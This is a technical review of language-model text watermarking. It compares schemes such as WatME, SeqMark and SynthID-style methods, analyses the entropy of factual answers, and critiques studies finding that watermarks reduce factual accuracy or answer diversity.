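The argument about risk is sound, but the experiment does little to support it. Mao and colleagues generated ten programs for each HumanEval problem, each with a different key. Among problems solved at least once, STA-1 averaged more than 3.1 working programs and the other distribution-preserving methods fewer than 2.9. But if each key produces only one program, all methods that preserve the probabilities of whole texts should give the same results on average. Measuring the risk would require many answers from each key.

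### Putting synonyms on opposite lists

The green-list rule can also waste the freedom to choose between words when a random split makes all of them red. If "ocean" and "sea" both fit and half the vocabulary is green, both will be red a quarter of the time. *WatME* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by grouping interchangeable words in advance, using a dictionary or a language model. At each step, the software first divides every group between the two lists, then splits the remaining words at random.

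Always putting one synonym on each list helps both the reader and the detector. For two equally likely synonyms with a bias of 2, random lists produce a green word 69% of the time on average, while splitting the pair raises this to 88%. A text made entirely of such choices would then need about 28 tokens instead of 110 to reach an expected z-score of 4.

Chen and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

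| Model | No watermark | Green-list rule | WatME, dictionary groups | WatME, model-written groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2 | 48.2 | 61.1 | 50.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.9 | 64.8 | 76.9 | 67.9 |

The dictionary version recovered about a third of the loss for Llama 2 and seven tenths for Vicuna, and the watermark was slightly easier to detect than with random lists. But two distribution-preserving watermarks in the same test roughly halved Llama 2's score, which suggests that something besides the green-list bias, such as the sampling settings, also reduced the scores.

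This method does not help with names and numbers. "Paris" has no synonym, so it stays in the part of the vocabulary that the software splits at random, and it can be red while "Lyon" is green. Many names also span several tokens, while the method's groups contain only common whole words.

Grouping words that aren't interchangeable would do more harm than not grouping words at all. If a language model listed 1686 and 1687 as interchangeable, the two years would always be on opposite lists. A model that gave the correct year, 1687, a 90% probability would then be right 77% of the time on average, compared with 83% under ordinary random lists. Even synonyms are interchangeable only in some contexts, since "sea" can replace "ocean" in many sentences but not in "the Pacific Ocean". Two annotators judged the groups usable but short of ideal.

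### Choosing among several drafts

All these methods decide one token at a time, so none of them can see whether an early choice will spoil the end of a sentence. *WaterSearch* describes a method that writes several versions of each short stretch of text and then picks one:

1. The software writes one version without a watermark and four with different random seeds.
2. It gives each version a score that combines its similarity to the unmarked version with its share of green tokens.
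3. It keeps the version with the highest score, adds it to the text and starts on the next stretch.

The detector has no record of which seed was chosen for each stretch, so it tries all four and takes the highest green count. Trying four seeds makes a high count more likely by chance. An unmarked stretch of 20 tokens has about a 2% chance of containing 15 or more green tokens under a single seed, but an 8% chance under the best of four. The detector corrects for this and combines the results from all the stretches.

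The table shows what the method added, in tests on Llama 2, to a watermark that bans red tokens altogether. The first three tasks have short answers, and the last two are code completion.

| Task | Detection rate, ban alone | Detection rate with drafts | Score, ban alone | Score with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoLA (factual knowledge) | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Copen (concepts) | 79.0% | 96.4% | 8.9 | 28.0 |
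| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 72.0% | 95.5% | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| LCC (code) | 93.0% | 95.0% | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| RepoBench-P (code) | 97.5% | 92.0% | 25.9 | 27.2 |

The average gain was about 5.5 points across ten tasks, three models and four underlying watermarks. However, the baselines were extremely damaging because the researchers used the same 95% detection target as Tu and colleagues. A score of 2.4 for factual knowledge is still close to zero. The main comparison also has no scores for unmarked text, so it doesn't show how much of the original loss remains.

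The high detection rates on short answers are also consistent with the limit that Huang and colleagues proved, but the watermark must have changed many of the answers or their wording to reach them.

Choosing the watermarked draft most similar to the unwatermarked one should filter out garbled text. It gives less protection against factual errors, because a sentence with the date 1686 is very similar to the same sentence with 1687. A check on names and numbers would suit factual text better than a general measure of similarity. The extra drafts require more computing power and memory, though the software can generate them in parallel. Even one watermarked draft alongside the unwatermarked one gave better text than the underlying watermark alone.

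### The one-word answer

These methods help most with long answers that mix forced and free words. Combining them could help further, for example by dividing synonyms between the lists and giving more weight to positions where the model had a real choice. A paragraph on how Newton came to write the *Principia* might then be long enough to detect, even if it was too short for the 2023 detector.

If the whole answer is "Paris", these methods have no alternative wording in which to embed a watermark. SWEET leaves the token unmarked, WatME has no synonym to use, and the drafts in *WaterSearch* would nearly all be identical unless the watermark forced a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that universally known answers remain an open problem for their method.

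The limit on how reliably a watermark can be detected in factual answers applies to every design that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Such a design has more entropy to use only if the user accepts a longer reply, which can state the same fact in several ways. Some newer watermarks are meant to use this variety by marking the meaning of whole sentences instead of single tokens.

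## How much freedom of wording factual answers have

People who disagree about watermarking facts often have different answers in mind. A one-word answer such as "Paris" can't be reworded, but a longer factual answer can. Here is a 60-word answer to a question about Newton's most famous book:

> Isaac Newton's most famous book is the Principia, which appeared in London in 1687. In it, he set out three laws of motion and a law of gravity that explained both falling objects and the orbits of the planets. The astronomer Edmond Halley encouraged him to write the work and paid for the printing, because the Royal Society lacked money.

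Sorting the words by hand gives roughly this split:

| Kind of word | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fact words | 14 | Newton's, Principia, 1687, three, gravity, Halley |
| Connecting words with an easy substitute | 15 | famous, book, appeared, explained, encouraged, because |
| Other connecting words, mostly set by grammar | 31 | is, the, of, him, to |

The answer could also begin with Halley, give the date last or leave out the Royal Society. These choices of order and detail mostly happen at the start of a sentence or clause, where one token determines which version the model writes.

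If each of the 15 replaceable words had one equally likely substitute, there would be 2¹⁵, or 32,768, versions of this answer, and the wording would have 15 bits of entropy. "Paris" has about 0.01 bits. But the model may be nearly certain to choose a particular word even when a reader would accept a substitute. If one word of each pair has a probability of 80%, the total falls to 10.8 bits. At 95% it is 4.3 bits, just under the 4.64 that Lattimore's bound requires for error rates of 1%. Whether such an answer is long enough to mark therefore depends on the model's probabilities as well as the number of replaceable words.

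Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of how many words are free to vary, identifying eight in a 55-word paragraph. In its illustration, seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version and four in the ordinary one. If half of the other 47 words match by chance, the z-score for the whole watermarked paragraph is only 0.8. Counting only the eight free words raises it to 2.1, still below the 2.3 needed for a false-positive rate of 1%.

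Real outputs also mix fixed facts with free wording. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, one correct answer about a patient gives a "fasting glucose range" of 145–162 mg/dL and a "postprandial peak" of 210. Another has the same numbers but uses "fasting sugar level" and "peak value". Even this small change loses the detail that the peak came after a meal, which is what "postprandial" means.

### Entropy at one token and over a whole answer

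Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "The capital of France is Paris" half the time and "Paris is the capital of France" the other half. The first word has 1 bit of entropy, and once the model has written it, every later word is certain. Someone who looked only at the later words would wrongly conclude that the model had only one way to word the answer.

The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the entropies at each position:

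H(answer) = H(first token) + H(second token | first) + H(third token | first two) + …

Each term is an average over all the beginnings the model might have written. Computing it exactly is impractical, so researchers usually generate one answer and add up the entropies along it. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) argue that this shortcut tends to underestimate the true figure because it ignores the answers the model could have written but didn't.

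Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) show in *LLM Probability Concentration* that entropy estimated from a single sampled answer is correct on average over many samples. Any one sample can still mislead. For example, if a model gives a one-word reply 90% of the time and otherwise writes an explanation with 50 bits of entropy, the whole-answer entropy is about 5.5 bits, but nine samples in ten would suggest only 0.5.

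A watermark that works on whole sentences therefore has no extra entropy to use, but it can use the available entropy more efficiently. In the example about France, a green-list detector counts all six words, although the key could influence only the first. A sentence-level detector counts the whole sentence once, so the forced words don't dilute the signal.

For factual answers, it also matters what the uncertainty is about. Whole-answer entropy splits into two parts:

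H(answer) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

Researchers estimate the entropy in the meaning by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring the entropy over the groups. Yang and colleagues describe this as semantic entropy, which other researchers use to detect made-up answers. In the example about France, the meaning has 0 bits of entropy and the wording has 1. If a model gives one year for a treaty a 70% probability and another year 30%, the meaning alone has 0.88 bits. A single entropy figure for a task doesn't separate meaning from wording. A watermark can use the entropy in the wording without changing the fact, but if it uses the entropy in the meaning, the key affects which year the reader gets.

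### Translations, summaries and code

Le and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on tasks in which the content is mostly fixed but the wording can vary. The models translated single sentences and paragraphs of eight to ten sentences from German news into English, summarized news articles in one sentence, and wrote short Python programs. For comparison, a model also continued news stories freely.

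Researchers measured variety by sampling 100 likely outputs for a task and using a language encoder to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the encoder's original vectors, the average similarity was 0.97 for translations, 0.92 for summaries and 0.59 for open-ended text. Good translations of a sentence are thus nearly identical in meaning, as expected.

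This similarity causes problems for older sentence-level watermarks. SemStamp, one of them, divides the space of vectors into regions with random planes and uses the key to make some regions green. The software then rewrites each sentence until it lands in a green region. If every good translation lands in the same red region, the software can only output a bad translation or fail to watermark the sentence. Le and colleagues call this region collapse and measure it by region entropy, which is high when the sampled outputs spread evenly over the regions. SemStamp's region entropy was 0.19 on translations and 0.71 on open-ended text.

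Their own method, SeqMark, magnifies the small differences between good sentences:

1. The software samples 50 likely versions of the next sentence and averages their vectors.
2. It samples a new version and subtracts the average from its vector, leaving only what makes this version different.
3. Random planes assign the result to a region, and the key and the previous sentence determine which regions are green.
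4. If the region is green, the software keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it tries again, up to a limit.

With this change, region entropy on translations rose from 0.19 to 0.81. The rise shows that the method spreads the sentences out, but it doesn't show that the model has more ways to translate them.

The table gives the F1 score for the short tasks and, in the last column, the detection rate on paragraphs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Humans wrote the unmarked texts.

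| Method | Sentence translation | Summaries | Code | Paragraph translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list rule | 45.7 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 11% |
| SWEET | 39.5 | 51.1 | 70.2 | 10% |
| SemStamp | 65.9 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 30% |
| SeqMark | 77.1 | 89.7 | 80.7 | 100% |

SeqMark barely changed the quality of the output. An automatic translation score fell from 87.4 to 87.1, and the share of working programs fell from 33.8% to 33.6%. On open-ended text, where the other methods already worked well, SeqMark detected 94% of passages, compared with 92% for the green-list rule.

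The scores for single sentences look better than they are, because a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 66.7 on equal numbers of marked and human texts. On sentence translation, only SeqMark beat that. SeqMark's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human texts. That rate is expected if a quarter of the regions are green, because a single sentence gives the detector only one yes-or-no result. At that setting, three sentences would all be green by chance 1.6% of the time, so the three-sentence answer about Newton would narrowly fail a 1% test even if every sentence were green.

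The paragraph result is much stronger. All 100 marked paragraphs were detectable, compared with 11 under the green-list rule, which left the translations just as good. Le and colleagues conclude that token-level watermarks in general waste the entropy of such tasks, but their main comparisons cover only the green-list rule and SWEET. They also tested one distribution-preserving method, STA-1, which scored 40.2 on sentence translation, but not Aaronson's rule or Google's tournament.

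Le and colleagues say that acceptable translations vary more than answers to factual questions or even computer programs, but they ran no experiment on factual questions. Their results also show that less variety doesn't always mean worse detection, since SeqMark did slightly better on code than on sentence translation.

SeqMark would have two problems with facts. If all 50 samples are "Paris", subtracting the average leaves nothing to mark. If the samples differ mainly in a date, the method magnifies that difference. Suppose a model gives the correct year, 1687, a 90% probability and 1686 the other 10%, the sentences with the two years fall into different regions, and one region in four is green. A quarter of keys force the right year, a quarter force the wrong one, and the remaining half don't affect the answer. If the software retries often enough, average accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.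 An average translation score could easily fail to reveal such errors.

Detection also requires the original prompt, because the software has to recreate the 50 samples. A faster version predicts their average with a small network, so it needs the prompt but not the language model. In a translation test, this version lowered the F1 score from 80.2 to 71.4.

### How training narrows the choice of words

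Entropy varies by task even within one model. *WaterMod* (2025) reports lower average entropy for school mathematics and code than for continuing a news story. Training a base language model to act as an assistant also lowers entropy. An early comparison, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), found a mean token entropy of 1.48 in a base model and 0.96 in its assistant version.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect by converting average entropy into a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. A branching factor of 2 corresponds to 1 bit per token. Across the tasks they tested, assistant training usually made the branching factor two to five times smaller.

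In story writing, fine-tuning one model on example responses lowered its branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training it on people's preferences then lowered it to 2.17. This is a drop from 2.0 bits per token to 1.2 and then 1.1, which more than triples the text a simple detector needs. Two common forms of preference training, including a reinforcement learning method called PPO, had the same effect. A variant that kept collecting preferences on the model's newest outputs preserved more variety. But in a 13-billion-parameter model called OLMo-2, preference training reduced the branching factor more than fine-tuning did.

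Training reduces the branching factor most at the start of a response, where it can drop from 12 to 1.2. The opening also shapes how the rest of the answer is framed, so training may remove much of the freedom over order and form that a factual answer has in theory. Yang and colleagues found that a few stock opening words, such as "Sure", were enough to make a base model's output similarly predictable.

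The branching factor usually falls further as a response goes on, though unexpected new information raises it again. Doubling the length of an explanation therefore increases its total entropy but may not double it.

Of the tasks tested, exam questions in science and mathematics are the closest to factual answers. The models wrote out their reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, and the software discarded the least likely tokens, which made up about a tenth of the total probability.

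| Model | Branching factor | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B, assistant | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, trained to reason at length | 1.23 | 0.30 |

If the answer about Newton had 0.30 bits per token, its roughly 80 tokens would contain about 24 bits, far more than "Paris" and well above Lattimore's minimum. But worked solutions aren't factual prose, and some of their bits reflect uncertainty about the solution itself. The models are also well behind those in use in December 2026.

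Detection tests on assistant models also show that entropy matters, but they don't measure short factual answers separately. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, contrast "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku. They ran Google's Gemma 7B assistant on 5,233 prompts and ranked the prompts by the entropy of the responses. Watermark detectors were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-entropy fifth of prompts than on the highest-entropy fifth. This probably understates the problem for brief answers, because the software prevented the model from stopping before 250 tokens, even when one line would have answered the question.

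In the same experiment, the distortion-free watermark that Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2023 reached only 61% accuracy at 100 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. Aaronson's rule reached 90.4% with the same model, so low entropy alone can't explain the 61% result.

A model's text can have low entropy and still differ from what a person would write. An assistant may explain Newton in nearly the same way every time without sounding like a human author. That predictability weakens the watermark but may help a classifier trained to recognise the model's style. Bahri and Wieting combined such a classifier with the watermark score, which raised accuracy on the lowest-entropy fifth from 75% to over 95% in one case. The classifier doesn't help with an answer like "Paris", which everyone writes in the same way.

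### Low temperature removes synonyms as well as errors

If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.7 and "work" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the choice has 0.88 bits of entropy. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.62 bits, and lowering it to 0.2 reduces it to 0.11. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes "book", so watermarks that preserve its probabilities have no random choice to use.

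A lower temperature makes a model less likely to state a year it considers improbable, but an operator can't lower it for dates and keep it high for synonyms without knowing which tokens carry facts. A higher temperature could make answers less accurate. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant's exam score fell from 78.5% to 75.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant's fell from 63.0% to 50.5%. Stronger models may therefore tolerate the extra randomness better, although their answers tend to leave less entropy for a watermark.

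### The missing measurement on Claude and Gemini

None of these experiments measured a deployed assistant on ordinary factual questions. According to Every, Anthropic has not published Claude's word-level probabilities, and Google's large test of Gemini compared user ratings rather than entropy.

Either company could settle much of the question by taking a fixed set of factual questions and sampling many unwatermarked answers to each, at the settings customers actually use. It would then report, for answers of different lengths:

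- the total entropy per answer, split into meaning and wording
- the entropy of fact tokens and connecting words separately
- the detection rate for watermarked answers to the same questions, at a false-positive rate of 1%

Outsiders can't reliably measure how much the wording of an answer could vary by asking Claude or Gemini the same question repeatedly. Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so estimating their entropy requires the model's probabilities. Watermarking can also make answers to a repeated question less varied, so the samples may understate the model's natural variety.

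If the wording of a typical 60-word factual answer had less than about 5 bits of entropy, no token-by-token watermark could be detected in it at error rates of 1% unless the watermark also used uncertainty about the facts or changed the model's probabilities. If the wording had 25 bits or more and detectors still missed the watermark, better detectors could catch at least some of the missed answers.

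## Whether a watermark that preserves probabilities still changes facts

A watermark that preserves a model's probabilities should not change the number of factual errors, on average over keys. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that three watermarks of this kind still lowered accuracy on questions whose answers were in the prompt. Either the guarantee fails in practice, or something else about the experiment lowered the scores.

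### Six watermarks at equal detection rates

The models answered from a supplied Wikipedia passage, much as a product that searches a company's documents would. This removes errors caused by misremembering the fact. Of the 1,000 questions, 250 each were about numbers, dates, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". Each model answered every question with and without a watermark. An answer counted as wrong if it left out a required fact, changed a value or contradicted the passage.

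The researchers adjusted the strength of each watermark until the detector caught the same share of marked answers for every watermark, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's net loss of accuracy in percentage points, which is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right.

| Watermark | Standard form preserves probabilities | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
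|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list rule | No | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | No | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | No | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | Yes | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-Max (Aaronson's rule) | Yes | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | Yes | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

GumbelSoft is a looser version of Aaronson's rule that makes repeated answers more varied. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results. At 90% detection, Mistral 7B lost 14.4 points with the green-list rule and 2.9 with the SynthID-style watermark, while Qwen2.5 14B lost 13.7 and 2.4. With the green-list rule, the losses were largest for numbers and dates.

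A 90% detection rate is hard to reach in text like this. The unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, or about half a bit of entropy per token. Reaching 90% with the green-list rule raised perplexity to 12.98 and garbled some of the text. One answer gave a patient's "fasting glucrose range" in "milligrm". At 50% detection, perplexity was only 3.01. Google and Anthropic say they accept a weak signal in factual passages, so the 50% column is probably closer to what they do than the other two.

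Other errors were fluent. When asked for a legal precedent, a model with the SynthID-style watermark changed "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson", and the wrong sentence had a lower perplexity than the right one. Wrong names of this kind appeared in 1.7% of the SynthID-style answers. Neither reading the answers nor scoring their fluency would be likely to reveal them.

### A push on the fact and a drift before it

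Ye and colleagues propose two causes, a direct push on the fact token and prefix drift from earlier watermarked words. In their illustration of prefix drift, the watermark changes "The meeting is on" to "The session is on". The new wording is harmless in itself, but it makes the model slightly less likely to continue with "May 12", the date in the passage, and more likely to write "May 21".

They write the total change in a token's score as

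change = push at this step + (score after the marked prefix − score after the unmarked prefix)

To isolate the second term, they watermarked the text but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. They then measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. With all six watermarks, the share of attention on the relevant fact in the passage fell as the watermark in the preceding text became easier to detect.

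In another test, they asked three questions in one prompt and moved the target question from first place to second and third. With a watermark, attention to the fact was lower when its question came later, but position made much less difference without one.

The attention results have a weakness because the researchers grouped runs by z-score. If the groups contained individual answers, freely worded answers would tend to be in the high-scoring group, and such answers may draw less on the passage even without a watermark. Part of the trend could then appear even if the watermark had no effect on attention.

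### Two repairs

Each cause has its own repair. In the first, software picks out the names, dates and numbers in the passage, and the watermark leaves the scores of those tokens unchanged. The second adds a correction to the model's attention scores for the facts in the passage. This correction depends on how strongly the text so far is marked and how far the answer has progressed.

After each repair, the researchers raised the watermark's strength until the detection rate was back at its target. These are the remaining losses for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

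| Watermark | 90% detected, no repair | Token repair | Both repairs | 98% detected, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list rule | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The token repair alone removed most of the loss at 90% detection, with almost no effect on speed. The remaining loss grew with the length of the answer. Under the green-list rule, it became the larger part of the loss after about 70 tokens, which fits a drift that builds up. Under the same rule, DoLa and DeCoRe, two general methods for reducing made-up answers, left losses of 9.6 and 3.2 points.

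The repairs show that accuracy can be recovered, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the loss. As written in the paper, the token repair's formula protects only tokens found in the passage. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 1687, the passage contains only that year, and the alternative is 1686. With a bias of 2, the watermark could favour 1686 but never 1687. The model would be right 72% of the time on average, compared with 83% under the ordinary green-list rule. Since the repair helped in practice, it must usually have protected the wrong alternatives too, perhaps because many numbers share digit tokens.

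Ye and colleagues do not report results for the attention repair on unmarked answers. Directing the model's attention to the facts in a passage might improve any answer, whether or not a watermark had weakened that attention.

SWEET did worse than the plain green-list rule, although it leaves predictable tokens unmarked. Ye and colleagues found that many fact tokens had an entropy above its threshold of 0.695, so the watermark still acted on them. Entropy can be high at a fact because there are several correct ways to write it. Before a date, for example, the probability may be split among "May 12", "12 May" and "the 12th". But SWEET treats this the same as a choice between two different dates. SWEET also marks fewer tokens, so it may need a stronger bias on each to reach the same detection rate.

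### Gains and losses should balance

Accuracy with and without a watermark can be broken down by what happens to each answer:

accuracy without = share right both times + share that went from right to wrong

accuracy with = share right both times + share that went from wrong to right

If the watermark preserves the probabilities of whole answers, marked and unmarked answers are equally accurate on average over keys, so changes from right to wrong must be as common as changes from wrong to right. This holds even with prefix drift. A marked answer may begin with "The session is on" and end with the wrong date, but the unmarked model writes that opening equally often, so its error rate already includes any resulting errors.

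In a further test at 90% detection, Ye and colleagues counted the changes in each direction for three more schemes:

| Watermark | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Interval reported | Interval expected from 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Watermark | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.6 | 3.1 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 5.6 |
| TextSeal | 7.7% | 3.8% | 3.9 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 1.8 to 6.0 |
| MorphMark | 16.4% | 4.3% | 12.1 | 11.5 to 13.7 | 9.4 to 14.8 |

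The last column treats the 1,000 questions as independent, and on that assumption two of the reported 95% intervals are much too narrow. Even so, the imbalance for the unbiased scheme is hard to explain by chance. There were 71 changes for the worse and 35 for the better, a difference about 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

The three probability-preserving schemes in the main test also lowered accuracy in all 27 combinations of scheme, model and detection rate. The smallest losses, at 50% detection, look oddly regular. Each scheme reduced the number of correct answers by five to eight per 1,000, and for any one scheme this loss differed by at most one answer across the three models. Counts that small would normally vary more by chance.

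### What a second unmarked sample would show

Ye and colleagues use the term "watermarking hallucination" for an answer that was right without the watermark but wrong with it. But the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed even without a watermark. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, two independent attempts go from right to wrong 9% of the time and from wrong to right another 9%. Using the same random seed for both answers doesn't prevent this, because a watermark such as Aaronson's replaces the seed's random numbers with numbers computed using a secret key.

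The experiment lacks a control that compares a second unmarked answer to each question with the first in the same way. This would show how many of the 71 errors are ordinary variation. The 35 changes in the other direction suggest that about half of the errors might be.

The control, a second unmarked run, would also show whether the choice of questions had inflated the baseline. If the researchers had favoured questions that the model happened to answer correctly on the first unmarked run, a second run would score lower with or without a watermark. They can't have kept only those questions, because 3.5% of answers went from wrong to right, but they may still have favoured them. If the second unmarked run was as accurate as the first, the net loss would have to come from something in the marked runs.

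### Watermarks pushed past their preserving settings

The tuning is the most likely source of the loss. In its exact form, Aaronson's rule has no strength setting because the key and the model's probabilities determine the token, so it has one detection rate on a given set of questions, not three. The same is true of the unbiased scheme in the further test, where a keyed number between 0 and 1 determines the token. The researchers must have changed something else to raise detection from 50% to 98%.

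Several changes would make the watermark easier to detect, but most would reduce accuracy. Rieff and colleagues tested a version of Aaronson's rule with adjustable strength, which they count as distribution-preserving only at zero strength. Larger matches in SynthID's tournament would also break its guarantee of preserving probabilities. Raising the temperature would help the detector too. Ye and colleagues used the same decoding settings for marked and unmarked text "unless an experiment explicitly varies watermark strength or detectability", an exception that could allow a higher temperature for marked text. A correct year with a 90% probability at a temperature of 1 has about a 96% probability at 0.7. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 would therefore lower accuracy on such a question by about six points, even without a watermark.

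Detection rates from another study support this explanation. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested probability-preserving schemes at published settings on open-ended texts of about 500 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, two DiPmark settings detected 69% and 74% of the texts, and the older scheme on which DiPmark builds detected 76%. Ye and colleagues report 90% and 98% for DiPmark on factual answers of at most 300 tokens. Since DiPmark had lower detection rates on longer, open-ended texts, it is unlikely to reach 90% or more on shorter, more predictable ones without a stronger watermark.

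The ranking of the losses also fits, since schemes whose natural signal was further below the target lost more accuracy. DiPmark has the weakest natural signal of the three preserving schemes and lost the most. Google's tournament, which Dathathri and colleagues found easier to detect than Aaronson's rule, lost the least.

SynthID hardly changed average translation quality at settings known to preserve probabilities. Wu, Cui and colleagues had models translate 1,000 texts once each and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation but is a poor test of factual accuracy. The score was 20.2 without a watermark, 20.4 with SynthID and 17.9 with the green-list rule at a bias of 2. ITS-Edit, an older preserving scheme, scored only 18.0, so calling a scheme probability-preserving doesn't guarantee good results.

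### The order of the decoding rules

Ye and colleagues also used rules that discard unlikely tokens. One, called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, in this case 90%. If 1687 has a probability of 92% and 1686 has 8%, top-p keeps only 1687, and the unmarked model is always right.

Only one option remains after this step, so a watermark applied afterward changes nothing. If the software applied Aaronson's rule first, 8% of keys would select 1686 before top-p could remove it. Errors would rise from 0% to 8%, even though the watermark had preserved the probabilities it received. Google's developer guide places SynthID after these rules. Research code that combines six watermarks could easily apply the steps in the wrong order, though nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

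### Repeated words bring back the same random numbers

When the same few preceding words recur within an answer, the keyed random numbers recur too, which can directly affect facts. Suppose a model writes that the *Principia* was "published in 1686", a date it had given a 10% chance, and then starts to correct itself with "or rather, published in". It now gives 1686 only a 1% chance.

With fresh random numbers, the model would repeat the mistake 1% of the time. If the hash covers only the last two words, Aaronson's rule reuses the old numbers, and the model repeats the mistake 10% of the time. This is because the random number that led to 1686 being chosen at a probability of 10% was unusually high, and in one case in ten it is high enough for 1686 to be chosen at 1% as well.

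SynthID-Text leaves such repeats unmarked. *CertMark* (2026), a scheme for hiding a longer message in text, instead generates new keyed numbers from the token's position. *TextSeal* (2026) can also leave repeats unmarked, but its main tests keep this option off because repeats of three or more words are rare.

Repeated hash inputs are unlikely to explain the losses in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Their decoding settings banned any three-token sequence from occurring twice in an answer, so a scheme that hashes three or more preceding tokens would never hash the same input twice. Repeats could affect only schemes that hash fewer tokens.

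### One key for every answer

Keyed numbers repeat much more often between answers than within one. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve probabilities across many answers that share the same keyed numbers. A detector works only if text written with the key differs statistically from unmarked text. If someone repeats a question often enough under one key, that difference must show up in the answers.

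They also calculate its size. Under Aaronson's rule, a fixed key and fixed preceding words move an average of

1 − Σ p²

of the probability from some tokens to others. For a model that is 90% sure of 1687, this is 18%, and for "Paris" at 99.9%, it is only 0.2%. Another type of scheme puts the vocabulary in a keyed order along a line and drops the first half of the total probability. It moves 10% in the case of 1687, since some true randomness remains.

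The later study by Wu, Cui and colleagues shows that the average across prompts can look very different from the result for an individual prompt. The second column of figures below comes from a test in which a model translated ten texts 1,000 times each with a fixed key. The drift is the average size of the change in a text's score, whether up or down.

| Watermark | BLEU, 1,000 texts once each | Drift per text under one key |
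|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0.12 |
| STA-1 | 20.6 | 0.84 |
| DiPmark, stronger setting | 20.5 | 1.66 |
| SynthID | 20.4 | 2.53 |
| Green-list rule, bias of 2 | 17.9 | 2.00 |

The first row compares two sets of unmarked translations, the kind of control that Ye and colleagues lack. SynthID changed the score of a typical text more than the green-list rule did, but the gains and losses cancelled out over many texts.

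This problem can also affect answers that begin differently if they use the same stock phrase before the fact. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the watermark built into vLLM, open-source software for running language models. This watermark applies Aaronson's rule with a hash of the last four tokens. If the same four tokens, such as a fixed label, come right before the fact in every answer, the keyed numbers for the fact are the same no matter what came earlier.

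In one test, Qwen2.5 7B gave ten short answers to each general-knowledge question. Without a watermark, all ten were identical for 36% of the questions. With the default watermark, they were identical for 99.9%. Adding random text to the prompt reduced that share only to 81%.

Applications that ask for several answers often take the most common one. With the watermark, the accuracy of that answer fell from 57.1% to 54.7%, because all ten answers were identical and so no better than one. Without the watermark, the share of answers that agreed also helped identify wrong answers, since a correct majority answer had more votes than a wrong one 83% of the time. With the watermark, that figure fell to 50%, no better than chance. So a watermark can preserve the accuracy of each answer but reduce the accuracy of a system that combines several.

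The fixes weaken detection. In a test on mathematics problems with structured answers, a detector caught 51.6% of responses with the shared key. Giving each of the ten responses its own key reduced this to 33.1%, because the detector has to try all ten keys and needs a higher score to avoid false alarms. Leaving a context unmarked once any of the ten responses had used it reduced detection to 28.6%. Guo and colleagues' own method adds a few earlier words to the hash so that fewer contexts match, and this raised the share of tokens marked from 53% to 68%.

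Restoring some true randomness also has drawbacks. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a change to Aaronson's rule that lets a prompt produce different answers under one key, but the changed rule no longer preserves unequal probabilities exactly. Wu, Chen and colleagues reduced the drift in translation scores almost to the level seen between two unmarked runs, but their detection rate fell from 95% to 41%.

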